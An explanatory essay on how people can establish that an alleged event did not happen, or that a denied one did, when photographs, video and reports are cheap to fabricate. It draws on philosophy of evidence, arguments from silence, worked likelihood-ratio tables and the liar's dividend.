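# Knowing that something did not happen when evidence is cheap to fake

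## What does it take to know that something did not happen?

Most of what people know about distant events comes from photographs, video, recorded speech and written reports made by others. Generative AI can now produce all of these cheaply. Synthetic media is the usual name for images, audio, video or text that such a system made or substantially altered. Its spread has made an old question more pressing, one that historians, judges and philosophers worked on long before computers. How can a community establish that an alleged event did not happen, and that a denied event did?

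Refuting a fabricated event and establishing a denied event are separate tasks. A fabricated event is one that did not happen but for which somebody has produced evidence. For example, 1News reported in *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) that trains in Lancaster, England, stopped in December 2025 because of a fake picture of a damaged bridge. A denied event did happen, but people dismiss the evidence for it as fake, as some did with the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

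People fabricated events long before synthetic media existed. In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) describe a Russian campaign that tried to make Americans believe in two invented emergencies, a chemical accident in Louisiana and an Ebola outbreak in Atlanta. Neither story spread far, because both lacked evidence and anyone could easily check them. Synthetic media can supply the missing evidence. People can still check such stories, and open-source investigators now do much of this work, using public material such as social media posts, satellite images, maps and registers. They spend a good part of their effort on provenance, the record of where a file came from and how it has changed since.

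### Why one trace can settle an occurrence

One shard of glass may be enough to show that a window on a street broke last night, but someone has to check every window to show that none did.

The philosopher of science Carol Cleland (2002) traces this difference to a fact about the physical world that she, following David Lewis, calls the asymmetry of overdetermination. Events have many widely scattered effects, and a small share of them can be enough to work out what happened. A baseball through a window leaves a ball on the bedroom floor and glass on both sides of the frame, and many different small handfuls of that debris would each be enough. Cleland (2012), in *Differences in the methodology and justification of the field sciences*, gives the example of a volcanic eruption, which leaves ash, rock debris, magma and a crater. A tiny fraction of that material is enough to infer the eruption,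 which is how geologists can be confident that one occurred at Yellowstone 2.1 million years ago.

The same fact makes real events hard to erase. Cleland illustrates this with the perfect crime. The criminal has to remove footprints, fingerprints, flakes of skin and disturbed dust, each separately, since wiping away one footprint leaves the next one intact. It would have been far easier not to fire the gun. The same fact also makes events hard to fake, because a forger who plants one trace has usually failed to plant the many others that should accompany it. For example, someone who fakes a picture of a fallen bridge has not put rubble in the river.

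Cleland acknowledges limits to the claim that one trace can establish an occurrence. Traces can fade or be too small and scattered to decode, and an event could in principle leave none. A decisive trace, which she calls a "smoking gun", distinguishes only among the explanations people have thought of so far. High levels of the element iridium in the rock layer from the time the dinosaurs died out could have come from volcanoes or an asteroid. Shocked quartz in the same layer then convinced most geologists that an asteroid was responsible, because volcanoes don't produce quartz of that kind. For a video of an explosion, the possible explanations now always include that somebody generated it. So one trace can establish an occurrence only if it is sound, meaning that investigators have good reason to think it genuine and no rival explanation accounts for it equally well.

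An event that never happened leaves no effects, so an investigator can only look where its effects would be and see whether they are missing. In the worst case, that means checking every place and time at which the event could have occurred.

### Bounded and unbounded negatives

How bad the worst case is depends on the claim. "This bridge did not collapse last night" is a bounded negative, because it concerns one structure and one night. Anyone who finds the bridge standing the next morning has completed the search, since a collapsed railway bridge could not be rebuilt overnight. "No massacre took place in this province" is much harder to check. The province may have hundreds of villages, and the claim may give no date. The dead may lie in unmarked graves, and the witnesses may have fled. Ruling out a massacre in one village leaves all the others to search. The list of places is finite, so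 the claim is unbounded only in practice, because no one could search them all. Other claims are unbounded in principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the standard example that failing to see a unicorn in one place does not establish that there are none.

When people say that you can't prove a negative, they usually have unbounded claims in mind. Tom Standage (2011) defends the slogan on this ground in *You can show something is definitely dangerous, but not definitely safe*. Members of the public often demand proof that a technology does no harm, and he answers that one can look for harm in one way and then another, but never rule out a kind that nobody thought to look for. He is right about that demand, because "no harm of any sort, to anyone, ever" puts no limit on what would have to be checked.

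As a general principle the slogan is false. The philosopher Steven Hales, in *You Can Prove a Negative* (2005), argues that one can prove a negative to the same extent that one can prove anything. Some of his arguments are purely logical. The law of non-contradiction is itself a negative (nothing is both true and false) and logicians can prove it. Any claim at all can also be rewritten as a negative, because "P" is equivalent to "not not-P". These points are correct, though they won't help anyone standing in front of a doubtful photograph. A third argument will:

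1. If unicorns had existed, the fossil record would contain evidence of them.
2. The fossil record contains no such evidence.
3. Therefore unicorns never existed.

The argument's form is valid, but an opponent can still ask for proof of the premises. Hales replies that if every premise needed a prior proof, nobody could prove anything, positive or negative. That's fair, but in practice the argument depends almost entirely on premise 1, that the record would have caught the event if it had happened. Refuting a fabricated event mostly consists of defending a premise like that one.

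The slogan's remaining objection is that negative claims can't be certain, but this applies equally to positive claims. Hales points out that a great many observations supported "all swans are white" until someone found black swans in Australia. In Prospect's *Grayling's question*, the philosopher A. C. Grayling argues that proof outside mathematics and logic means evidence of a kind and quantity that makes it irrational to reject the conclusion. By that standard, seeing a bridge still standing proves that it did not collapse.

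The slogan influences judicial reasoning, though it shouldn't. *The Negative Effect Fallacy* (2017), an article on statistical reasoning in United States federal courts, objects to judicial opinions that start from the premise that proving a negative is never easy. It attributes part of the problem to the word "negative" having an arithmetic meaning as well as a philosophical one. Showing that a law reduced something is no harder in principle than showing that the law increased it.

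Someone defending a bounded claim can also drop its bounds during an argument. Hales describes the believer in Bigfoot who, after each failed search, suggests the creature is in the next stand of trees. Someone who shared the picture of the broken bridge could say it was a different bridge, or that the damage is on the side nobody photographed. Each of these is a new claim, and some may deserve a new check, but none of them supports the original one. It therefore helps to specify what supposedly happened, where and when, before anyone starts to look.

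### Proof by an incompatible fact

An alibi proves that something did not happen by establishing a positive fact that could not be true if it had. If a suspect was in Leeds at nine o'clock, she was not robbing a shop in Cardiff then, and the police don't need to examine the shop to know it. This is easier than searching everywhere for signs of the alleged event, because the positive fact is itself an occurrence, and one sound trace can establish that something occurred.

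Chesney and Citron open their article with a fake image that circulated after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. It showed González, one of the surviving students, tearing up the US Constitution. In the genuine footage, the sheet was a shooting target. That footage was already circulating widely at its original source, so checking the fake was quick. Nobody had to examine González's whole life, because the genuine footage covered the same moment as the fake.

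How investigators describe what they have seen affects what they can conclude. "Two people saw the bridge whole at seven this morning" is a stronger statement than "nobody has seen the bridge broken", and it can settle a question that the weaker one leaves open. The philosopher Elliott Sober makes a related point about fossils. If finding an intermediate form would favour common ancestry between two species, then not having found one must count at least slightly against it. But finding fossils that are not intermediate is a more specific observation, and it may or may not count against common ancestry. Sober argues that when the more specific observation is available, one has to reason from it.

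Alibis have two weaknesses. An alibi must be incompatible with the accusation, so being in Leeds at nine is no help if the robbery was at two. The evidence for it can also be forged. Chesney and Citron foresaw accused people using altered video that appears to contradict the accusation, which they thought risky unless nobody involved had the means to expose the fraud. They also foresaw alibi services that would log customers' lives continuously so that they could always show what had really happened, though they thought the loss of privacy would be considerable. Such a service would not help with the province, because no single fact excludes a massacre there, although a great many separate facts together might.

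### The silent smoke alarm

Often nobody knows of a fact incompatible with the event, only that no signs of it have turned up. Absence of evidence means that nobody has found signs of the event, while evidence of absence is a finding that makes the event less likely to have occurred. Absence of evidence is strong evidence of absence when the event, if it had happened, would very probably have left signs that someone would have found.

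The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a person wakes at night, thinks she smells smoke, and puts the chance of a fire at 10 percent, but the smoke alarm is silent. Suppose also (the figures are invented) that a working alarm sounds in 95 of 100 fires and goes off for no reason on 1 night in 100. Silence then has a probability of 99 percent if there is no fire and 5 percent if there is one, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 20 in favour of "no fire". Her starting odds were 9 to 1 against a fire. Multiplying by 20 makes them about 180 to 1, so the chance of a fire drops to about half a percent.

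Now let her remember that she may have taken the battery out.

| State of the alarm | Chance of silence if no fire | Chance of silence if fire | Likelihood ratio for "no fire" | Chance of fire after silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working | 99% | 5% | about 20 | 0.6% |
| Even chance that the battery is missing | 99.5% | 52.5% | 1.9 | 5.5% |
| Battery certainly missing | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |

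Her hallway is silent in every row, but the rows differ in how likely the alarm was to sound. With no battery, the ratio is 1, so she learns nothing from the silence.

The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is too strong. The online essay collection Read the Sequences explains why. The probability of a claim before anyone looks for a sign of it is a weighted average of its probability after seeing the sign and its probability after not seeing it. If seeing the sign would raise the probability, not seeing it must lower it. With a working alarm, the sound would raise the chance of fire from 10 percent to about 91 percent, so silence must lower it below 10 percent. But the drop can be too small to matter. Cleland reports that before geologists found the crater of the asteroid they thought had struck at the end of the dinosaurs' era, they generally agreed that failing to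 find it would not count heavily against the impact, because geological processes might have destroyed the crater.

### Who has to show what

When the evidence doesn't settle a question, people fall back on the burden of proof, the obligation to supply adequate support for a claim. Whoever has the burden and cannot meet it loses the argument, at least for now. In *You look but do not find*, the philosopher Deborah Brown places the burden on those who assert that something is probable enough to take seriously. Someone who doubted, for lack of evidence, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction did not also have to prove that it had none.

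This gives a sensible answer for a fabricated event when the claim comes without evidence, because someone who announces that a bridge has fallen owes other people a reason to believe it. But a convincing picture looks like a reason, and once it circulates, everyone else has to answer it.

The burden of proof is easier to abuse when someone denies an event. A person who says "That video is fake" is claiming that somebody made or altered the video, and ought to give some support for that claim, but in practice may get away with giving none. In a paper drafted in July 2018 and published in the *California Law Review* in 2019, Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit someone gets by calling authentic evidence fake, because people know that convincing fakes exist. They set it apart from the other harms in their survey, which require a forgery that persuades people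 that something fictional took place. They also predicted that the dividend would grow as efforts to teach the public about deep fakes succeeded, since an audience that has learned to doubt recordings will doubt genuine ones too.

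## When is silence evidence that nothing happened?

Most people are confident that the Eiffel Tower did not collapse last night, though hardly any of them have checked, because they think they would have heard. This is an argument from silence, in which someone infers from the lack of any record or report of an event that it did not happen. The smoke alarm was an easy case because it is a single device that either sounds or doesn't. News of a fallen tower reaches most people only through witnesses, reporters and editors, any of whom may fail to pass it on.

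### Goldberg's conditions

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg (2011) named a chapter after the thought: *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*. His term for what makes the thought reasonable is "epistemic coverage", or coverage for short, meaning how reliably a community's sources would detect an event of a given kind and report it. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, credit him with the first systematic account of when such inferences are good ones. The account has five conditions:

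1. There is a source that the hearer relies on for events of this kind.
2. The source covers such events reliably, so it would find out about one and report it.
3. Enough time has passed for it to do so.
4. The hearer has come across no report.
5. The hearer is receptive, meaning that a report would have reached them if there had been one.

By breakfast, all five conditions hold for the Eiffel Tower and an ordinary newspaper reader. A hiker who has spent the week in the mountains without a phone has heard nothing either, but she isn't receptive, so hearing nothing gives her no evidence. Ten minutes after a bridge supposedly fell, a lack of news is weak evidence that it didn't, but by the next morning it may be strong evidence.

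Pedersen and Kallestrup extend the account from news to any source of evidence, including eyesight. Their central principle is that, for a high proportion of claims, a person relying on a good source has evidence for the claim if and only if it is true. Such a source rarely misses a truth or raises a false alarm. They show that, with a source like this, lacking enough evidence to justify believing a claim is itself enough evidence to justify believing its negation. This conclusion is much stronger than the point that silence must make a claim at least slightly less probable.

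An argument from silence depends on the source rarely missing events. Reporting events that did not happen is a separate failing, which can occur by accident or because somebody fabricated a report. In December 2012, for example, *Der Spiegel* accidentally put an obituary of the elder George Bush online, nearly six years before he died. A high overall reporting rate can also mislead. A newspaper could report 95 of every 100 important events in a country and still miss everything that happens in one valley, so its overall record would be irrelevant to an alleged event there.

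### What silence is worth

Let the detection rate, d, be the probability that an event, if it happened, would produce a genuine report that reaches us. Suppose for now that nobody fabricates reports. Silence is then certain if the event did not happen and has probability 1 − d if it did, so the likelihood ratio in favour of "it did not happen" is 1/(1 − d).

Suppose a rumour says that a bridge has collapsed, and a reader gives it a 10 percent chance of being true before checking the news. If the news would have reported a real collapse with 95 percent probability, silence is 20 times as likely if the bridge is standing as if it has collapsed, and finding no report lowers the chance of a collapse to about 0.6 percent. If the bridge is somewhere remote and the probability of a report is only 30 percent, the factor is about 1.4, and the chance of a collapse drops to about 7 percent.

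| Detection rate | Likelihood ratio for "it did not happen" | Chance it happened, if 10% before | Chance it happened, if 50% before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 1.4 | 7% | 41% |
| 73% | 3.7 | 3% | 21% |
| 95% | 20 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 99% | 100 | 0.1% | 1% |

The likelihood ratio depends on how often the sources miss an event, so halving the miss rate doubles the strength of silence as evidence. Raising detection from 95 to 99 percent multiplies the ratio by five, while raising it from zero to 73 percent multiplies it by less than four. Refuting a fabricated event from silence alone therefore requires nearly complete coverage.

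The starting probability also matters. If a rocket launch was 90 percent likely to go ahead, silence from sources that detect 95 percent of launches still leaves a 31 percent chance that it happened.

### Missing records in history

Historians have to estimate d for writers who died long ago. They give most weight to an omission when the writer meant to list every fact of some kind and could have known them all. Tacitus set out to list the peoples of Germany, so if he leaves one out, that is some evidence that it wasn't there. Omissions from ordinary narratives are weaker evidence. Pliny the Younger wrote two detailed letters about the eruption of Vesuvius without mentioning the destruction of Pompeii, and Marco Polo's book leaves out the Great Wall, though most historians think he did go to China.

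Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* sets out and applies three questions from the philosopher Timothy McGrew. If the event happened, how likely is it that the author noticed it? If he noticed it, how likely is it that he recorded it? If he recorded it, how likely is it that the record survived and that historians today know of it? Multiplying the three probabilities gives an approximate value for d, though strictly a minimum, since evidence might arrive by another route. If each is 90 percent, d is 73 percent, and silence raises the probability that the event didn't happen from 50 to 79 percent. If each is 67 percent, d is 30 percent, and silence raises that probability from 50 to just under 60 percent. I suspect many historians would be content with "probably noticed, probably recorded, probably survived", even though together these can make silence very weak evidence. McGrew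 holds that anyone arguing from silence should defend each of the three separately.

Milstead's own example is an argument by the Victorian critic Walter Cassels about Papias, a second-century bishop whose books are lost. The fourth-century church historian Eusebius quotes Papias but does not report that Papias knew the Gospels of Luke and John. Cassels inferred that Papias didn't know them, and that they either did not exist yet or had no authority. Any record by Papias of the Gospels' standing would have had to reach us through Eusebius. Milstead allows a 95 percent chance that each man noticed their standing but at most a 40 percent chance that each recorded it, because Papias was collecting oral sayings and Eusebius had little reason to cite support for books that nobody disputed. Milstead assumes that Papias's record would have reached Eusebius, and gives Eusebius's record a 25 percent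 chance of reaching us.

These figures multiply to a detection rate of under 4 percent, so silence would raise the probability that the event did not happen from 50 percent to about 51 percent. The 25 percent looks too low to me, since the history in which Eusebius would have recorded the fact survives. But replacing it with 100 percent only raises the detection rate to 14 percent and the result to 54 percent. All the inputs are guesses, but the argument is weak for any plausible values.

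Silence can be much stronger evidence in archaeology. In the early 1930s Judith Marquet-Krause excavated Et-Tell, the mound that scholars generally identified with the biblical city of Ai. She reported no remains from the Middle or Late Bronze Age, and many scholars concluded that the conquest of Ai described in the Book of Joshua did not happen. People who live in one place for a generation leave a lot of broken pottery, and pottery lasts, so a careful dig that finds none is good evidence that nobody lived there at the time. This reasoning fails for nomads, because they leave little behind.

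A modern news event also differs from the case of Papias because many people can report it. If ten sources work independently and each has a 30 percent chance of reporting an event, the chance that at least one reports it is 97 percent. But if all ten take their foreign news from a single agency, they will all be silent when it misses the event, so d is no higher than the agency's own detection rate, however many of them the reader checks.

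### When is it reasonable to stop looking?

An argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is false because nobody has shown that it is true. Logic textbooks have traditionally listed it as a fallacy, but the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton held that it can be reasonable when a body of knowledge is closed, so that people would know if the claim were true. A railway timetable is meant to list every train, so a passenger who finds no 4:10 to York can conclude that there isn't one. A list that a friend made from memory wouldn't support that conclusion, because she may have forgotten some trains.

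Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, connects this with Goldberg's work. For Walton, people close a question through argument, by making claims and answering challenges. Hundleby treats coverage as a special case that involves very little argument. The hearer dismisses a surprising claim at once, because both sides can see that they would have heard if it were true. I find this helpful because it shows what an opponent can legitimately challenge. Someone who still believes the bridge collapsed can give a reason why the news would not have got out, and the question then has to be reopened. For this reason, Walton treats the conclusion as a presumption, and he thinks it is a mistake to take the other side's failure to prove a claim as deductive proof that the claim is false.

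*There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* argues, against the usual accounts, that some arguments from ignorance seem acceptable even without closure. Acquitting a defendant for lack of proof is a plausible example, since nobody assumes that guilt always comes to light. But the acquittal settles how to treat the defendant without establishing that the crime never took place, so it doesn't much help someone trying to find out what happened.

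The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi has argued that laypeople lose their grounds for trusting scientific experts unless the experts answer even poor objections. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, replies that people who can't tell good objections from bad ones can't judge the answers either, but that they can rely on a version of Goldberg's thought, that experts would have dealt with the objection by now if it were a good one. If Levy is right, a reader with good news coverage can likewise reject a false story about a fallen bridge before any fact-checker rebuts it.

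The reader may not have good coverage. Levy stresses that coverage depends on how the sources actually behave, which a person can be wrong about. Two people can reason the same way and feel equally sure, even though only one of them has sources that would have reported the event.

### Four ways to be wrong

In an article for the Illinois Times, Goldberg describes telling a friend that extreme global poverty had fallen greatly over two decades. The friend confidently denied it, reasoning that he would have heard about it. The decline was real but had received relatively little news coverage. A gradual change has no single day on which it becomes news, so someone can follow the news closely for twenty years and miss it. Goldberg gives other examples of things a person's usual outlets may not report, such as conditions in the local prison.

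One reply, which Levy accepts in some form, is to limit the inference from silence to matters that the news does cover. He would not dismiss a video claiming that scientists had slightly revised their estimate of how much the climate warms when carbon dioxide doubles, or that they had redated the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini, because such changes might never make the news. He maintains that coverage still protects the broad outlines of beliefs that are central to public policy. Goldberg's friend makes me doubt this, since the trend in world poverty is both broad and central to policy. The inference is safer for sudden, visible events such as a bridge collapse than for trends, where it makes more sense to look up the statistics than to wait for news.

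Even a sudden event needs somebody there to report it. Goldberg points out that many Americans still assume a level of local coverage that disappeared along with their local newspapers. A killing in central Paris is much more likely to be detected than one in a village with no reporter and no phone signal, and a war can lower the chance of detection within hours. Judging what silence means therefore requires using the chance of detection in the place in question, even when it is too low for silence to show whether anything happened.

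Suppression is harder to deal with. *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (2012) discusses an example of silence from the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze". A racehorse disappears at night and the dog in the stables does not bark. Holmes can't conclude that nobody came, because the horse is gone. He concludes that the visitor was someone the dog knew. Silence supports every explanation that would lead us to expect it, and we would expect it just as much if something happened and somebody stopped the news getting out as if nothing happened.

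The possibility of suppression limits how strongly silence can show that nothing happened. In the bridge example, the starting probability of a collapse was 10 percent, and the sources would catch 95 percent of collapses. If there is a one in five chance that the authorities would have hidden a collapse completely, the detection rate drops to 76 percent, and silence leaves a 2.6 percent chance of a collapse rather than 0.6 percent. Better reporters would hardly help, because even if they caught every collapse that nobody hid, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 5.

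Anyone can allege a cover-up to rescue a claim that has no evidence, so the allegation needs evidence of its own. Hiding a large event usually takes many people and leaves traces, such as closed roads or families asking where their relatives are. One in five would be far too high an estimate of the chance of hiding what happened to a bridge in a city full of phones, but it might be too low for a death in a secret prison, where the people who control the building also control the records.

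Sometimes reports exist but never reach the person drawing the inference. *Epistemic Bubbles and Contextual Discordance* (2024) uses a distinction from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. An epistemic bubble lacks relevant information or sources, while an echo chamber may contain dissenting views that others actively undermine. A bubble violates Goldberg's receptivity condition. Even if the community has excellent coverage, d is low for a person in the bubble because d counts only the reports that reach them. Reports do reach people in an echo chamber, so they have no silence to argue from, though they may reason as if they did.

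Treating silence as evidence that nothing happened can also keep people in an information bubble. Goldberg imagines a devoted Fox News viewer who dismisses reliable reports about climate change because he hasn't come across them on Fox. That would be reasonable only if Fox were very likely to have carried such reports and their source were unreliable, and he has checked neither. Once he has seen a report from any source, he has to weigh it against the silence of his usual sources.

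Goldberg suggests that being aware of these assumptions can help. A more demanding step is to list similar events that other sources have since confirmed and count how many one's own sources reported at the time. If someone's usual news sources missed seven of the last ten floods in a region, hearing nothing about an eleventh is only weak evidence that it didn't happen. This count tends to overstate the share of events the sources report, because events that nobody reported can't appear on the list.

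## What does cheap fabrication do to evidence and to silence?

The calculations about silence so far are based on the assumption that nobody fabricates reports. Fabrication makes reports weaker evidence, but its effect on silence is less obvious.

### What a report is worth when anyone can fake one

People trust video partly because faking it used to take a lot of time and money. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) contrasts video with sketches and spoken statements, which take almost no time or money to make up. The philosopher Don Fallis develops this point in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). A deepfake is a realistic video made with machine learning, usually of a person saying or doing something they never said or did. Fallis uses Brian Skyrms's account of information, on which a signal carries information to the extent that receiving it changes the probability of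 some state of the world. A video of a collapsing bridge carried a lot of information when such videos hardly ever appeared without a collapse. The more often they appear without one, the less information each of them carries. This includes the genuine videos, because viewers can't tell them from the fakes.

The detection rate, d, needs a counterpart to express this. Let the fabrication rate, f, be the probability that a fabricated report of an event reaches us, whether or not the event happened. Suppose that readers can't distinguish fabricated reports from genuine ones, and that a real collapse makes a fake neither more nor less likely. If the bridge is standing, a reader sees a report of its collapse with probability f. If it has collapsed, she sees nothing only when the genuine report fails to reach her and no fake reaches her either, which has probability (1 − d)(1 − f). The likelihood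 ratio of a report in favour of a collapse is therefore:

[1 − (1 − d)(1 − f)] / f

In the table, d stays at 95 percent and the starting probability of a collapse at 10 percent.

| Fabrication rate | Likelihood ratio of a report for "it happened" | Chance of a collapse after a report | Likelihood ratio of silence for "it did not happen" | Chance of a collapse after silence | How often silence follows a non-event |
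| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 95 | 91% | 20 | 0.6% | 99% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 15% | 20 | 0.6% | 40% |
| 95% | 1.05 | 10.4% | 20 | 0.6% | 5% |

A report raises the reader's confidence that the event happened from 10 percent to near certainty when fakes are rare, but leaves it close to 10 percent when f is 95 percent.

The ratio for silence is 20 in every row. The probability of silence is 1 − f if the bridge is standing and (1 − d)(1 − f) if it has collapsed, so f cancels when the first is divided by the second. The absence of a fake is equally likely in both cases, so a reader who finds no report learns about the bridge only from the absence of a genuine one, which is as informative as it would be without fakes.

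A higher f makes silence rarer without making it weaker evidence. With f at 1 percent, silence follows 99 of every 100 nights on which the bridge stays up. With f at 95 percent, it follows only 5 of them, and on the other 95 she finds a report of a collapse that she can neither believe nor dismiss. This is a particular problem for refuting fabricated events, because an argument from silence requires silence, whereas a sound trace can still establish a real event when there are many fakes.

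The result assumes that fakes are equally likely whether or not the event happened, which may not be true. Forgers may be busier when nothing has happened, perhaps because genuine footage of a real collapse leaves little demand for fakes. If f is 60 percent when there was no collapse and 20 percent when there was, the value of silence drops from 20 to 10. If forgers mostly embellish real events instead, f might be 60 percent after a collapse but only 5 percent otherwise. A report is then worth about 20 and silence almost 50. Fakes that accompany a real strike or flood therefore do much less damage to this kind of reasoning than fakes of events that never happened, though they still add to the liar's dividend.

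### Recordings as a check on testimony

Recordings also affect people who never watch or hear them. Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that audio and video have long served as a "backstop" that keeps spoken and written testimony honest. Sometimes a recording corrects a false statement directly. Richard Nixon and his aides denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up. Then he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks.

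Rini thinks a less obvious effect is more important. People describing a public event know that somebody may have filmed it, so even dishonest people have a reason to be accurate. She suspects that false testimony has declined a good deal since recording became widespread, though she offers examples rather than measurements. If she is right, recordings have reduced the fabrication rate of ordinary testimony. Once people can dismiss any recording as a deepfake, that rate could rise too, even among people who never use AI.

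One of her examples is an argument from silence. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, was accused of grabbing a reporter's arm and pulling her away from the candidate. The campaign replied that none of the more than 100 reporters present, nor any camera, had captured the incident. This was a reasonable kind of argument, because a crowd of journalists is very likely to record what happens in front of it. But reporters then found two videos, shot from different angles, that showed Lewandowski doing it. The videos settled the matter because nobody thought anyone could have faked them overnight. A campaign in the same position today could say that both were fakes, and asking for a recording would no longer be a fair test for either side.

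Even a genuine recording is evidence that something did not happen only for the period and place it covers. Rini mentions the journalist Max Holland's theory about the Zapruder film, the home movie of John F. Kennedy's assassination. According to Holland, the first shot came before Zapruder started filming, but investigators wrongly assumed that the film covered the whole shooting. They then had to fit three shots into too short a time, and conspiracy theorists seized on the inconsistencies.

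Rini predicts a series of "backstop crises", public disputes in which someone plausibly dismisses an apparently damning recording. She expects these disputes to make people treat recordings less like something they have seen for themselves and more like something they have been told. She compares such recordings to a painting of a Greek temple at Agrigento in Sicily. She had been there and thought the picture looked wrong, and a photograph confirmed that the painter had chosen a viewpoint that doesn't exist. If a video deserves no more trust than that painting, it can't settle a disagreement between two witnesses. Only experiments can show whether viewers react this way.

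### When a false denial takes knowledge away

People can fabricate denials of real events as well as reports of events that never happened. Gilbert Harman described a case of false denial in 1973, which Madison's *On Social Defeat* examines in detail. Someone assassinates a political leader. His associates, fearing a coup, announce on national television that the bullet missed him and killed a secret service man. But a reporter at the scene has already phoned in the true story, which appears in the final edition of his newspaper. Jill reads it and believes it. Her belief is true, and so is everything she assumes about how the story got into the paper. Harman nevertheless holds that she does not know the leader is dead, because she is surrounded by contrary reports that she happens to have missed.

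In Harman's earlier version, from 1968, Tom reads the true story in a room full of people who have heard the denials and no longer know what to believe. Harman found it absurd to say that Tom alone knows what happened merely because he has less information than everyone else.

Madison isn't persuaded. Jill was lucky to come across the newspaper rather than the broadcast, but plenty of knowledge depends on that kind of luck, and given what she read, it was no accident that she got the right answer. Someone who still denies that she knows can say that her method was to trust respectable news sources in general, which could easily have misled her that day. The disagreement is then about how to describe her method, and philosophers have no settled way of doing that.

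Jill is clearly worse off once she turns on the television. Suppose she starts out 10 percent confident that the leader is dead, and the newspaper story multiplies the odds by 95, which raises her confidence to 91 percent. If she thinks the televised denial is 20 times as likely with the leader alive as with him dead, her confidence falls to 35 percent, although the newspaper story is accurate. If she instead realises that the associates would certainly deny a false story and would deny a true one half the time, the denial only halves the odds, and her confidence falls to 84 percent. How far a false denial misleads her depends on whether she sees that the associates had a reason to issue it. Neither they nor someone who collects the liar's dividend by calling a genuine video fake has to forge anything.

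Some philosophers think fakes can keep a person from knowing what happened even when she is watching a genuine video and has heard no one deny it. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* (2021) bases this argument on a well-known thought experiment in which Barnaby looks out of a train at a real barn, in countryside where most of the apparent barns are painted façades. Most epistemologists say he doesn't know it is a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a façade. According to the argument, someone who watches a real video on a site full of deepfakes is in the same position.

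*Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* points out that the philosopher Duncan Pritchard can't respond that sophisticated deepfakes are still improbable, because his theory concerns how easily a belief could have been false rather than how probably. He needs that distinction to explain why the holder of a lottery ticket doesn't know before the draw that it will lose, however long the odds. For someone deciding whether to stop the trains, though, the probability is more useful. If the fabrication rate is 1 percent, a report is worth 95, but if it is 60 percent, she should send someone to look at the bridge.

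### Listening only to vetted sources

One remedy is to ignore the flooded feed and rely only on sources that check what they publish. A news agency that verifies every report will miss more real events than the open feed does, because some true stories can't be verified. Suppose its detection rate is 80 percent and its fabrication rate is 1 percent. A report from the agency then multiplies the odds that the event happened by about 80, and its silence multiplies the odds that it didn't happen by about 5.

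Silence from the agency is weaker evidence that nothing happened than silence on the open feed. If a reader starts with a 10 percent chance of a collapse, silence from the agency lowers it to 2.2 percent, while silence on the open feed would lower it to 0.6 percent. But when there has been no collapse, she gets silence from the agency 99 percent of the time, compared with only 40 percent on an open feed with a fabrication rate of 60 percent. If fakes were rare on the open feed, she would do better to keep reading it, since filtering would make her miss more real collapses and gain her almost nothing. She also has to wait longer before the agency's silence counts as evidence, because the agency needs time to check.

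The philosopher Keith Raymond Harris similarly argues, in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, that a video has the force of testimony, so viewers should judge it by its source and not by how real it looks. Footage that is strong evidence when it comes from a reputable broadcaster is weak evidence when it comes from an anonymous account. A camera that cryptographically signs its recordings could in principle be a vetted source too.

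Copying is one of several things that can break the arrangement. If two agencies check stories independently, reports from both multiply the odds that the event happened by about 6,400, and silence from both divides them by 25. If the second agency reprints the first's stories without checking them, those factors stay at 80 and 5, and a forger who fools one newsroom has fooled both. A reader who sees the same story from both may not know whether the second agency checked it.

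Forgers also have more reason to target a trusted channel. If they learn to get past the agency's checks, and the share of non-events it reports rises from 1 to 10 percent, the likelihood ratio of its reports falls from about 80 to about 8. Readers may go on trusting the agency as much as before, because one that still rejects nine out of ten non-events can seem reliable.

People can also trust the wrong channel or refuse to trust a good one, as Harris acknowledges. Widely trusted broadcasters carried the 1969 Moon landing live, but some viewers still decided it was a film production.

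### How many clips were there to choose from?

A fabrication rate depends partly on how many attempts the forger gets. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, work this out for scientific results, but their reasoning also applies to news. They argue that the strength of a result depends almost entirely on how often something equally convincing would turn up if the claim were false. People underestimate how often this would happen because they compare the result with everything that might have appeared instead of with what the system tends to produce. Phantom evidence is the difference between a result's perceived and actual strength.

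In their illustrative example, an observer imagines a million possible outputs, but the generator effectively has only 50. A single attempt has a 90 percent chance of looking convincing if the claim is true and a 2 percent chance if it is false. The observer thinks a convincing result is 900,000 times as likely if the claim is true, when it is really 45 times as likely. If somebody makes 20 independent attempts and shows only the best one, the chance of a convincing result from a false claim rises to 33 percent, and the ratio falls to 2.7. With about 35 attempts, a false claim is more likely than not to produce a convincing result.

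When judging a video of a burning refinery, it helps to know how many clips the person who posted it had to choose from. They may have generated dozens and discarded the ones with melting chimneys. They may also have searched years of old footage for a fire with a similar skyline, so that the footage is genuine but the caption is false. If they had many clips to choose from, a close match between the video and the alleged event is weak evidence. Footage from a fixed security camera is stronger evidence, because someone chose the camera's position before anyone knew what would happen there. Outsiders can rarely count the discarded clips. Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge a similar difficulty in science, where it is often unclear how many analyses a researcher could have tried.

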